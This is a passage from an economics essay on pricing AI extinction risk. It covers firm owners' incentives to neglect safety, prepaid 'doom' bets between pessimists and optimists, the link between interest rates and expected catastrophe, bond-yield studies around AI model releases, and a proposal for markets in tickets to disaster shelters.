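The owners of a firm that wins such a race could become extremely rich, but only if they survive. The risk of extinction reduces the average value of this survival-conditional payoff surprisingly little.

Suppose an owner could cut corners to raise his chance of winning a prize G from 20% to 40%, but doing so would also raise the chance that everyone dies from 5% to 10%. He collects the prize only if he wins and survives, so his average prize rises from 0.19G to 0.36G. He gains 0.17G on average, but his chance of dying rises by 5 percentage points, so he should refuse only if he values his life at more than 3.4 times the prize.

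The largest risk he would accept also depends on how much someone who is already rich can benefit from more money. Suppose death scores 0, his present life scores 80, and the best life that any amount of money could buy scores 100. Then no prize can justify more than a 20% risk of death. If the scale has no upper limit, a large enough prize can justify any risk short of certain death.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked the same question for humanity as a whole, using a benevolent planner who chooses between faster growth from advanced AI and a lower risk of extinction. A planner with a realistic degree of caution would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk remained. The gains could outweigh the loss of humanity's future only if there were no upper limit to how good people's lives could become.

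A company's owner has reason to accept more risk than this planner, because he takes a large share of the profits and counts only his own life among the losses.

### Fund managers who sell disaster insurance

Investors have a related problem, because a fund manager who takes hidden risks can look skilled for years. Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund and each year sells insurance against a market crash that has a 5% chance of happening that year. He charges a fair price of about $5.3 million, and if the crash comes he must hand over everything in the fund, including that payment.

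In a normal year the fund earns 5.3%. The manager keeps a fifth of that, about $1.05 million, as a performance fee and pays the rest to his investors. In a crash the investors lose everything. Before fees the strategy earns nothing on average, so the fees the manager can expect over ten years, about $8 million, come entirely at the investors' expense. He has a 60% chance of getting through the decade without a crash.

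Taleb and Sandis give a formula for what such a manager can expect to earn if he carries on until the crash:

γ · E⁺ · F / (1 − F).

Here γ is his share of the profits, E⁺ is the average profit in a good year, and F is the chance that a year is good. In the example this comes to 0.2 × $5.26 million × 19, or $20 million. The size of the investors' loss does not appear in the formula, so he has no financial reason to limit it.

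A good record does little to distinguish a skilled manager from an imitator. Suppose one manager in ten can earn 5.3% a year safely, and the other nine match that return in good years by selling crash insurance. An investor who picks a manager with a record of ten good years has only about a 16% chance of finding a skilled one. A performance fee pays the skilled manager and the imitator the same amount in every good year, so changing its size cannot attract one without attracting the other.

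*Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) shows that even skilled managers may give up profitable strategies for trades that lose money on average but make them look more skilled for a while. In the paper's model, the best way to do this is to take a hidden risk of a rare, very large loss.

Companies that neglect safety can look well managed for the same reason. In 98 years out of 100, the firm in the table that spends nothing on care reports $50 million more profit than a rival that spends $50 million.

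### Clawbacks and bonds

A clawback lets investors take back past fees after a loss. Suppose the fund holds the manager's fees for five years and pays them only if there has been no crash. His expected fees over the five years fall from about $4.5 million to $4.1 million. The arrangement still benefits him, since at worst he works for nothing. But Makarov and Plantin find that long-term contracts can deter this kind of gambling by bringing payment forward or delaying it according to the manager's whole record.

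A bond posted in advance puts the manager's own money at risk. If he forfeits $20 million in a crash, he loses an average of $1 million a year, which cancels his average fee. He would then bear a fifth of the losses and take a fifth of the profits. A bond of $10 million would leave him about $500,000 a year ahead. *Price of liquidity in the reinsurance of fund returns* (2020) describes real first-loss schemes, in which managers cover losses from their own deposit but owe nothing beyond it, so the size of the deposit limits how much they can lose.

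A large bond also shuts out skilled managers who do not have $20 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) raises the same concern about requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can do dangerous work.

A bond can ensure there is money for the victims of an ordinary disaster, but, like a court award, it cannot deter extinction. It could still affect a company's behaviour if an inspector returned part of it each year for good safety work. The inspector would have to recognise good safety work before anyone knew whether it had prevented a disaster.

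### When owners misjudge the risk

Most of these calculations treat owners as risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain or loss. This fairly describes a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies. A founder whose whole fortune is in one firm may be more cautious and spend more on safety. Shavell finds that cautious owners with enough assets will also buy liability insurance. Risk-neutral owners who could not pay for all the harm never buy it, because part of the premium would cover losses that they could leave to the victims.

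Shavell also treats care as effort rather than money. If care costs money, it is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because after an accident the victims would have taken that money anyway. With a 1% chance of an accident, the firm saves only about 1% of what it spends on care, and Trout agrees that the effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

A more serious assumption is that the owners know the probabilities. Suppose a firm has $1 trillion in assets, enough to pay for all the harm in the table, but its directors think each risk is a tenth of its true size. They will make the same choice as the firm with $100 billion and spend only $50 million on care. Making the firm pay for all the harm would not correct their mistake. And if several firms are considering the same dangerous project, the first to go ahead is likely to be one that has underestimated the risk.

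## Bets and loans in which the pessimist is paid first

A pessimist who bets that the world will end cannot collect her winnings afterwards, so she has to be paid in advance. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays her now, and she pays back a larger sum if the disaster has not happened by a set date. If it does happen, she has had the use of the money. A few people have made such bets about AI. This arrangement solves the payment problem, but observers can learn little from it about what either side believes, because it is very nearly a loan.

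### From ounces of gold to PayPal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, proposed an "apocalypse bet" in 2007. In his example, one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020, and another thinks it will happen in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and then receives two ounces a year until 2030. If the world ends in 2020, the first person has collected ten ounces and returned none. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would produce a predicted date for the apocalypse.

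The economist Robin Hanson replied that it would only produce an interest rate. Each ounce in the example comes back doubled after ten years, a return of about 7.2% a year. Whether people accept that return might also depend on how impatient they are and whether they trust the other side to pay, and Hanson thought it would be very hard to separate such reasons from beliefs about the end of the world. Yudkowsky resisted at first, but by 2012 he had accepted the objection. In the comments on the forum post *Betting on bad futures*, he called it "a bit knockdown" and wrote that he should have just said "Oops."

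The post discussed a similar proposal by another economist, Garett Jones, who suggested on the blog Econlib (2012) that people who expect disaster should sell "uninsurance". They would take the premium at the start and pay out only if the disaster didn't happen. For $1 today, he thought, a seller might promise $2 in twelve years if she could offer collateral, meaning property that the buyer could take if she failed to pay. Without collateral, she might have to promise $4. A buyer who would accept a secure $2 would need $4 only if he saw an even chance of getting nothing because of ordinary default, apart from any risk of disaster.

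In January 2017, more than four years after his "Oops", Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist with a perfect record in public bets who considers the fear of AI fanciful. Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately uses AI to end the world. He would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it ended.

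The largest of these bets was made in 2024 between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn, an investor. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought that AI with general human-level abilities would arrive within five years and would then have about a 90% chance of causing doom. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo reports that he paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

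Colbourn then made a smaller bet with Caplan. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn received $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. None of the three bets had come due by December 2026.

### What the terms imply

In all three bets the pessimist owes double, but the time allowed varies a great deal.

| Bet | Time until repayment | Interest per year, after inflation | Breakeven chance of disaster |
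|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3 to 4 years | 19% to 26% | about 40% |

The last column assumes that the pessimist regards 5% a year as fair compensation for waiting. In the 2024 bet, €10,000 would grow at that rate to about €12,000 by January 2028. If p is the chance of disaster, she expects to pay back (1 − p) × €20,000. The two amounts are equal when p is 40%, and she gains on average if p is higher.

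On this reading, the bets are consistent with what the bettors have said. Colbourn thought there was roughly an even chance that humanity would not survive long past the 2024 bet, so he could accept a breakeven of 40%. Yudkowsky only needed to believe that the risk by 2030 was above 6%.

Grilo made the same calculation for his side of the bet. He could earn about 5% a year on shares after inflation, so the bet was worth making if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. He expected to realise 90% of the possible benefit. An extinction risk of one in ten million a year accounts for almost none of the missing 10%, so nearly all of it must reflect other risks, such as default.

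Grilo could have left extinction out of his calculation, since neither shares nor winnings would be any use to him if it happened. Anyone who would otherwise have left the money invested should prefer the bet, provided they trust Colbourn to pay, even if they think extinction is very likely.

In 2017, Caplan said he saw his wager with Yudkowsky as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at that rate he could have doubled his money without it.

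### Why an ordinary loan does the same job

Nobody repays a bank after the end of the world either. A pessimist who wants $100 to spend now can therefore bet or borrow, and in both cases she pays only if she survives. Let B be what she will owe on the bet and L what she would owe on a loan due the same day. On average, the bet costs her more than the loan by

(1 − p)(B − L).

Her belief p changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so the same option is better whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 90%. If she could borrow $100 for thirteen years at 3% above inflation, she would owe $147, and the loan would be better than Yudkowsky's bet. At 8% she would owe $272, and the bet would be better.

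Readers of Jones's post made this point in 2012. One of them, gwern, thought long-term debt was probably the better method because debt markets are so large. In 2024 a reader told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet, because he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI, and pay back about €15,000 four years later.

Colbourn answered that no bank would lend to him because he had no stable income, although he owned a rental house and had substantial investments. He could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose his collateral if the lending platform failed. The bet also cost more than those loans, unless their rates rose substantially. His decision to bet is much stronger evidence about his access to credit and his wish for publicity, which he readily admitted, than about how likely he thought extinction was.

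The 40% in the table is therefore a breakeven only for someone who has no cheaper way to raise the money. The bet is a poor deal for anyone else, however pessimistic they are.

Bets on events that people will survive are easier to interpret. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people agreed in August 2026, on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Three of them staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the other two. The breakeven probability is 20%, and no ordinary loan would give the first group $240,000 if the economy took off. The odds still do not translate exactly into a probability, because a dollar would be worth less to the winners after a boom that made everybody rich.

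### Collateral and default

A person who is sure the world will end in 2029 has no reason to keep any money for 2030. In the discussion under *Betting on bad futures*, one commenter argued that such a person would spend everything by then, and that a lender who foresaw this would refuse to lend. The borrower might still repay the debt from later earnings, unless she went bankrupt. Another commenter thought that believing in doom within a year was a reason not to trust someone with a loan. Among pessimists, lenders would therefore favor those who half expect to survive, because they are the safest to lend to.

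Collateral protects the lender, but it can leave the pessimist worse off than if she had never made the bet. Suppose she has €20,000 in savings that earn 5% a year after inflation. She bets on the 2024 terms, pledges all her savings as collateral and spends the €10,000 she receives. If the world ends, she has spent no more than she could have spent from her savings without the bet. If the world survives, her savings have grown to about €24,000 and she hands over €20,000, which leaves her with about €4,000. If she had instead spent €10,000 of her savings and made no bet, the other €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000.

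A reader put a similar argument to Colbourn, who replied that he expected to need savings anyway. He gave humanity about an even chance of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep about half his money for the longer term. His reply explains why he had money to pledge, but not why he would pledge it instead of spending some of it.

His better answer was that he expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double by 2028 if the world survived, so selling €10,000 of them would cost him more than the €20,000 he owed on the bet. This makes sense if he was right about his investments. But as another reader observed, someone in that position is "betting on high rates of returns to capital, not really on doom".

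A house makes better collateral than savings because the owner can still live in it. However, Colbourn had been told that a contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable. He also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the bet is settled, but this would tie up his funds and require both sides to trust the third party. Automated cryptocurrency contracts would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake, though he accepted that strangers could not be expected to take his word.

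Grilo agreed to the deal partly because paying PauseAI felt to him much like making a donation, and because Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more confident of repayment. Another reader worried that the same motive gave Colbourn a reason to default. If he really thought that money could prevent extinction, he might spend everything on campaigning and have nothing left to repay if the world survived. Colbourn rejected this outright, and blamed that kind of short-term thinking for much of the danger from AI.

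Several readers asked to take Grilo's side of further bets with Colbourn, who had offered to go as high as $250,000. One was willing to stake a six-figure sum, and another would consider up to $10,000, but only with security such as a building. Colbourn was finding it difficult to guarantee that he would pay. More lenders could not solve that problem, even though competition among them ought to have lowered his interest rate and one reader claimed that a proper market would have given him much better terms.

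### A prophecy with a date

Under the right conditions, people's choices between money before and after a predicted doomsday can reveal whether they believe the prediction. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that on 21 May 2011 the saved would rise to heaven and everyone else would begin five months of torment. Earlier that month, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered people leaving his Bible study a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later, after the predicted date.

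Each participant looked at a page of amounts from $1 to $500 and circled those they would rather wait for than take $5 immediately. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew an amount at random. The participant received that amount later if they had circled it, and $5 immediately if they had not. Nobody could gain by misstating their preferences, because the amount on offer depended only on the draw.

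Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 would not wait even for $500, and the other would wait for $200. The researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but do not claim to know the date. Half of them would wait for $7 or less.

For the Adventists, who did not share the prophecy, $500 in four weeks was worth about $357 at once, at their median rate. If the believers were otherwise equally patient, one who preferred $5 at once to $500 in four weeks must have thought there was at most a 1.4% chance that the later money would be any use, and so must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. The sample is small, but ordinary impatience could not explain a gap of that size.

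The experiment avoided the main weaknesses of the AI bets. The believers had nothing to repay, so the experiment did not depend on their honesty or credit. The Adventists provided a normal interest rate for comparison, and their willingness to wait suggests that participants trusted the researchers to pay.

The short wait also mattered, because an even chance of doom within four weeks would have doubled the sum a participant demanded, from $7 to $14. The same chance spread over thirteen years raises the breakeven interest rate by only about 5.5 percentage points a year. Two borrowers' rates can easily differ by that much because one has a steady job and the other does not.

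### Whether pessimists should be borrowing heavily

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. Tyler Cowen makes a related challenge in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), where he says pessimists could bet on falling markets and use the profits to relieve suffering for a few years before the end. Many pessimists told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, in which case prices would not fall beforehand and there would be no profits to spend.

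The behavior of Camping's followers gives Caplan some support. Newspapers reported that believers were emptying their bank accounts or winding down businesses, and several participants told Augenblick and colleagues they were making similar decisions. But those people were almost certain of disaster and expected it within weeks.

How much a pessimist should borrow depends heavily on how sure she is of doom. Suppose a woman expects to live another forty years and has $2.4 million to spend, including future earnings, or $60,000 a year. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years. If each 1% rise in her spending adds the same satisfaction, and she can borrow without interest, she should spend about $107,000 a year for five years and $53,000 a year after that. This benefits her about as much as a permanent 4% increase in spending. If the chance of doom is 90%,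 she should spend about $282,000 a year for five years and $28,000 a year after that, which benefits her about as much as a permanent 80% increase.

Real lenders charge interest, and few would lend against wages she might earn in twenty years. If she had to repay double, as Colbourn must, a 50% risk would give her no reason to borrow. She would have an even chance of surviving to repay $2 for each dollar borrowed, and she would be no richer then than she is today. Caplan's charge is therefore weak against people who put the risk at 10% or 50%, and much stronger against anyone who is 90% sure of doom within a few years.

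*You can't really bet on doom*, a forum post, retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer scientist who gave a 99% chance that AI would cause human extinction within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and he avoided the question. The post accepts that he missed a chance to be convincing, but its main explanation for such behaviour is social. A person who cashes in a pension to pay for a bunker and a farewell tour will lose the trust of colleagues, and may find it harder to persuade officials that the danger is real. If the disaster comes two years late, she will also spend those years in debt, perhaps with a resentful family.

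According to research cited in the same post, people who know they are dying handle money much as before, apart from medical bills and moderate changes in things like giving and investment. So we can't conclude that someone who fears extinction is insincere because she hasn't gone on a spending spree.

Heavy borrowing also does not prove that someone expects the world to end. An old or seriously ill person who does not care about his heirs could happily take $100 now and promise $200 in 2030. The bettors tried to deal with this by binding their heirs. Under the 2017 terms, Yudkowsky's main heir takes over the debt if that person inherits more than $200 from him. This works only if the pessimist cares about his heirs or the lender can make them pay.

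Many people who worry about AI still prepare for survival. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) recommends that they live a fairly normal life and keep saving for retirement in case the future turns out to be normal. Practice seems to vary. One post on an effective altruism forum is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, but a reader replied, "Datapoint: I put money in my pension." Another reader pointed out that some American retirement accounts let savers withdraw their contributions early, so a saver who fears disaster gives up less by saving than it seems.

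Caplan also assumes that a sincere pessimist would spend the money on pleasure. Colbourn wanted it for a campaign to prevent the disaster, and thought a given sum would help PauseAI far more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2028. A pessimist like him should borrow if more money would reduce the risk. If the money arrives too late to do that, or there is nothing useful to fund, even someone certain of doom has little use for it. Partly for this reason, Simon Lermen has proposed that pessimists bet on the passage of protective policies, so that they win in futures where they are more likely to be alive.

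### Bets as publicity

Colbourn said his major motivation in 2024 was "signalling" how seriously he took the danger, and he thought a smaller stake would not have the same effect. He would have preferred to bet against someone who wanted to speed up AI development, because beating someone who also worried about AI would impress fewer people.

One reader of Grilo's post thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor expects to lose money and make up for it in publicity. The reader who suggested an ordinary loan said Colbourn could have repaid about €15,000 on one. If that is right, Colbourn agreed to pay at least €5,000 more by betting than he would have on a loan, provided the world survives. An observer who overlooked the publicity would mistake the extra €5,000 for evidence that Colbourn was pessimistic or had miscalculated. Colbourn denied that he expected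 to lose money, given his investments and his estimate of the risk.

The 2017 bet was also meant to attract publicity. Yudkowsky required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and, jokingly, that he was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to prevent it. The $100 stake was too small to matter much to either man, but both could expect people to talk about the bet.

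The pessimist also gets publicity for her warning as soon as she makes the bet, and that publicity can hurt her only if she survives. If the world is still here on the repayment date, her opponents can announce that she was wrong, even if she only claimed a 50% risk.

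## What interest rates reveal about expected disaster

The interest rates in the AI bets depended on each pessimist's savings, credit and wish for publicity. Millions of savers and institutions trade government bonds, so one person's circumstances hardly affect their interest rates. If most of those savers expected to die soon, they would have less reason to save, and governments would have to pay more interest to borrow from them.

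The effect should appear in the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Consider a woman deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year. She would rather have the dollar now, she may not live to spend it, and if she expects to be richer next year an extra dollar will matter less to her then. The interest has to make up for all of this. In the textbook formula, the real rate r is approximately

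r = ρ + δ + θg.

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth in spending per person, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists call θ risk aversion, because it also determines how much people dislike gambles.

If impatience is 1%, growth is 1% and θ is 1, the real rate is 2%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 4%. A bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in thirty years would then cost about $31 instead of $55. The price falls by nearly half because a 2% risk every year leaves a 55% chance of surviving thirty years.

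Disasters that people expect to survive can push rates down instead, because people save more to prepare for them. Uncertainty about growth has the same effect.

Small risks are hard to detect in interest rates. A 3% chance of extinction over the next thirty years would add only about 0.1 percentage points to a thirty-year rate. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the yield on US thirty-year bonds moved by that much on a single day in October 2026.

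### Testing the formula

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a forum post in January 2023. If investors expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, they would save less and long-term real rates would be high. But 30- to 50-year real rates were low. The economists concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would.

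Later that year Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for evidence that the formula works. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, in the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and ten other countries. For a larger sample, they took the rates on ordinary bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' inflation predictions, from surveys covering 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk.

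When forecasters raised a country's expected growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, its real interest rate typically rose by 0.2 to 1 points, depending on the measure, and by about 0.5 on average. Changes in growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The main analysis excluded cases where a growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys. An AI boom with growth of 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, would be far outside the range of these data.

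Nobody has comparable data on changes in extinction risk, so for that part of the formula Chow and colleagues relied on theory and on studies of how people save when their own life expectancy changes. They cite Baranov and Kohler (2018), who found that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also cite Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), who studied people carrying the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. Carriers who learned early that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

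These people were responding to the prospect of their own deaths, and could still leave money to their families. The evidence on dangers that everyone shares is more limited. Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that people tended to save less where they were more afraid of nuclear war, but the pattern was only suggestive.

### Rates are no longer low

The US ten-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had reached 2.95% by 3 December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Thirty-year rates have risen even further from their low of −0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 year real interest rate*). In August 2026 the US Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years according to *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Tipswatch, 2026).

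The observation behind the 2023 post is therefore out of date. In the formula, a yearly extinction risk 1.35 percentage points higher would explain the whole rise in the ten-year rate since 2022, as would growth 1.35 points higher if θ is 1. But a similar thirty-year bond sold at a yield of 3.465% in October 2001, when fear of AI is very unlikely to have been the reason.

Financial analysts have mostly attributed higher interest rates to growth, inflation and borrowing. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mainly because investors expected faster growth, but thought inflation and government deficits mattered more (The News International, 2026, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that investors might expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing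 AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Robertson (2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*) linked high real rates across major economies to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments.

Two episodes in late 2026 give conflicting evidence about whether AI fears move interest rates. In mid-October an AI scare coincided with a sharp fall in US rates, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. In early November investors worried about tighter rules for data centres sold AI shares, but long-term rates barely moved. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) took this as evidence that deficits, not AI, had driven rates up.

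Halperin himself did not treat the rise as proof that investors had come to share Silicon Valley's growth expectations. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discussed why those expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. He and his co-authors released a new version of their paper in June. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it again finds that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth, and where faster growth follows. It also covers exceptions, such as a boom that brings so many new products that people value extra money as much as before.

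### Bond yields around new AI models

Interest rates reflect everything that affects saving and borrowing, so Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the part due to AI by studying how bond yields changed when laboratories released new models. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise.

One study examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since outside experts had early access to some of the models.

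Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often a fall this large would occur by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random trading dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the yield changes around them. For ten-year bonds, fewer than 1% of the random sets produced such an extreme change over a window of 15 trading days on either side. They had tested many maturities, which made a striking result more likely to appear by chance. After correcting for this, they put the probability of such a result at about 4%. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%, which is weak evidence.

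The median forecast on a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, where the corrected probability of a chance result was 0.7% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one.

Random dates would be a poor comparison if laboratories tended to release models one after another, or to time them around other events. A second test kept the real release dates and shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The results were weaker, with corrected probabilities of 3% and 12% for the 17 releases, though this test also had to leave out everything after early July 2025. The falls remained when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, but dropping some combinations made them statistically insignificant. The result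 for long-term bonds also remained when they drew the random dates only from days with central bank meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions.

The direction is surprising. If faster progress made investors expect extinction or a boom sooner, yields should have risen.

### How large a change in beliefs

To infer investors' beliefs from these falls, Andrews and Farboodi used inflation-linked bonds to estimate interest rates between ten and twenty years ahead. Those rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around an average release than at other times. In the formula, this could mean that investors lowered δ, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, by the same amount. With θ at 2, it could instead mean that they lowered expected growth by half as much, 0.049 percentage points a year. A mixture of the two would also fit, but greater uncertainty about growth appears to explain very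 little of the fall.

The extreme outcome could be extinction or abundance, so bond yields would have moved in the same way whether investors became less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it.

Over 30 releases, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by a total of 2.93 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Their estimate would have had to start at least that high or rise between releases. A starting estimate of 2.93% a year does not fit easily with a real rate of only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Real rates also did not fall over the whole period. In mid-December 2025 the thirty-year rate was 2.61%, almost exactly its highest level in Multpl's records up to then, so something must have pushed rates back up between releases.

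A change in the chance of extinction also cannot explain the whole pattern, because long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked bonds around the releases. Investors therefore seem to have lowered their expectations of inflation as well.

### Other reasons for yields to fall

Andrews and Farboodi think some of their model's assumptions are implausible, and discuss three other explanations. In each, good news about AI can lower yields even if investors expect faster growth.

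The first is that AI may make shareholders richer while reducing everyone else's wages. Workers who expect to earn less save more, and if they put the money in safe bonds, yields fall. In Caleb Maresca's model of this, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), produced the opposite result. A household's share of the income from AI depended on its wealth when AI arrived, and competition for wealth raised one-year rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Neither result depends on people fearing extinction.

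Ricardo Caballero's explanation is a savings glut. Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do. If most of the gains from AI go to them, they will have more money to invest, and some of it will go into bonds. This can happen even if ordinary people's incomes don't fall.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so lenders would worry less about the government's finances and accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this. The price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, although five-year bond yields fell. Yields on company bonds also fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward.

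None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news about progress but did not rise after bad news. The bad news may not really have been bad. Metaculus has a second question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. Its probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases that pushed back the date for general AI, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But almost all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters already put the probability above 95% by the autumn of 2023.

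### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample were closed, meaning that the laboratories did not release the trained models. Other companies, including Meta and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added these to an earlier version of the study, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases.

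Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved in the same directions, but by less. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero, which would remove the implausibly large total.

The open models were usually less capable than the best closed ones, and many came from China. But neither model quality, country of origin, nor changes in the Metaculus forecast accounted for the difference. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

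Investors might think open models make extinction more likely, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. They might equally expect open models to spread the benefits of AI and speed up growth. Björkegren also suggests that many firms may need to borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would raise interest rates without any change in beliefs about the distant future. Open and closed models use similar technology, so a simple belief that AI is dangerous or valuable would not move interest rates in opposite directions.

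The 30 releases in the newer study and the 47 in Björkegren's overlap heavily and come from the same period of about three years. More releases will help show whether the pattern is real.

### Who would correct the rate

Suppose thirty-year inflation-linked bonds yield 3%, and a trader thinks they would yield 4% if other investors took the risk of extinction into account. She can borrow such a bond, sell it, and hope to buy it back more cheaply. If the bond makes a single payment at the end and other investors accept her view after one year, its price will be about 24% lower than if the yield had stayed at 3%. If they take twenty years, the bond will have only ten years left and the difference will be about 9%, which gives her less than half a percent for each year she kept the position open.

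A trader who correctly expects extinction profits only if other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. One who correctly expects an ordinary AI boom will be alive to collect when growth figures eventually confirm her forecast. We should therefore expect traders to correct mistakes about growth sooner than mistakes about extinction.

She would also be trading against investors who have little interest in the question. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to meet payments due decades from now, and they owe nothing if everyone is dead. Few fund managers have clients who would wait thirty years for a trade to pay off.

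Interest rates can still be evidence against extreme claims about what investors believe. If savers generally thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and planned accordingly, that alone would add about seven percentage points to the ten-year real rate, which is only 2.95%. Either few savers believe this, or those who do keep saving anyway, as some AI pessimists still pay into their pensions. A 5% chance would add only about half a point. The rate could easily include that much, but analysts could not isolate it because they disagree about deficits, inflation and growth.

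## Markets on shelters, near misses and policies

Nobody can isolate the risk of disaster from a bond's price, because the price depends on so much else. The price of a doom contract would depend only on that risk, but no winner could collect. Robin Hanson therefore looked for something people could buy now that would keep its value until as close to the end as possible. He chose a place in a shelter. Its owner would not need money after the disaster, because her reward for foreseeing it would be survival.

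### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson's *Refuge Markets* describes an imagined refuge in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and the doors open every six months for supplies and new residents. The amateurs enter with tickets for particular dates, which the organisers auction years in advance and the owners can resell. If a disaster begins during a ticket holder's stay, the staff seal the doors with her inside.

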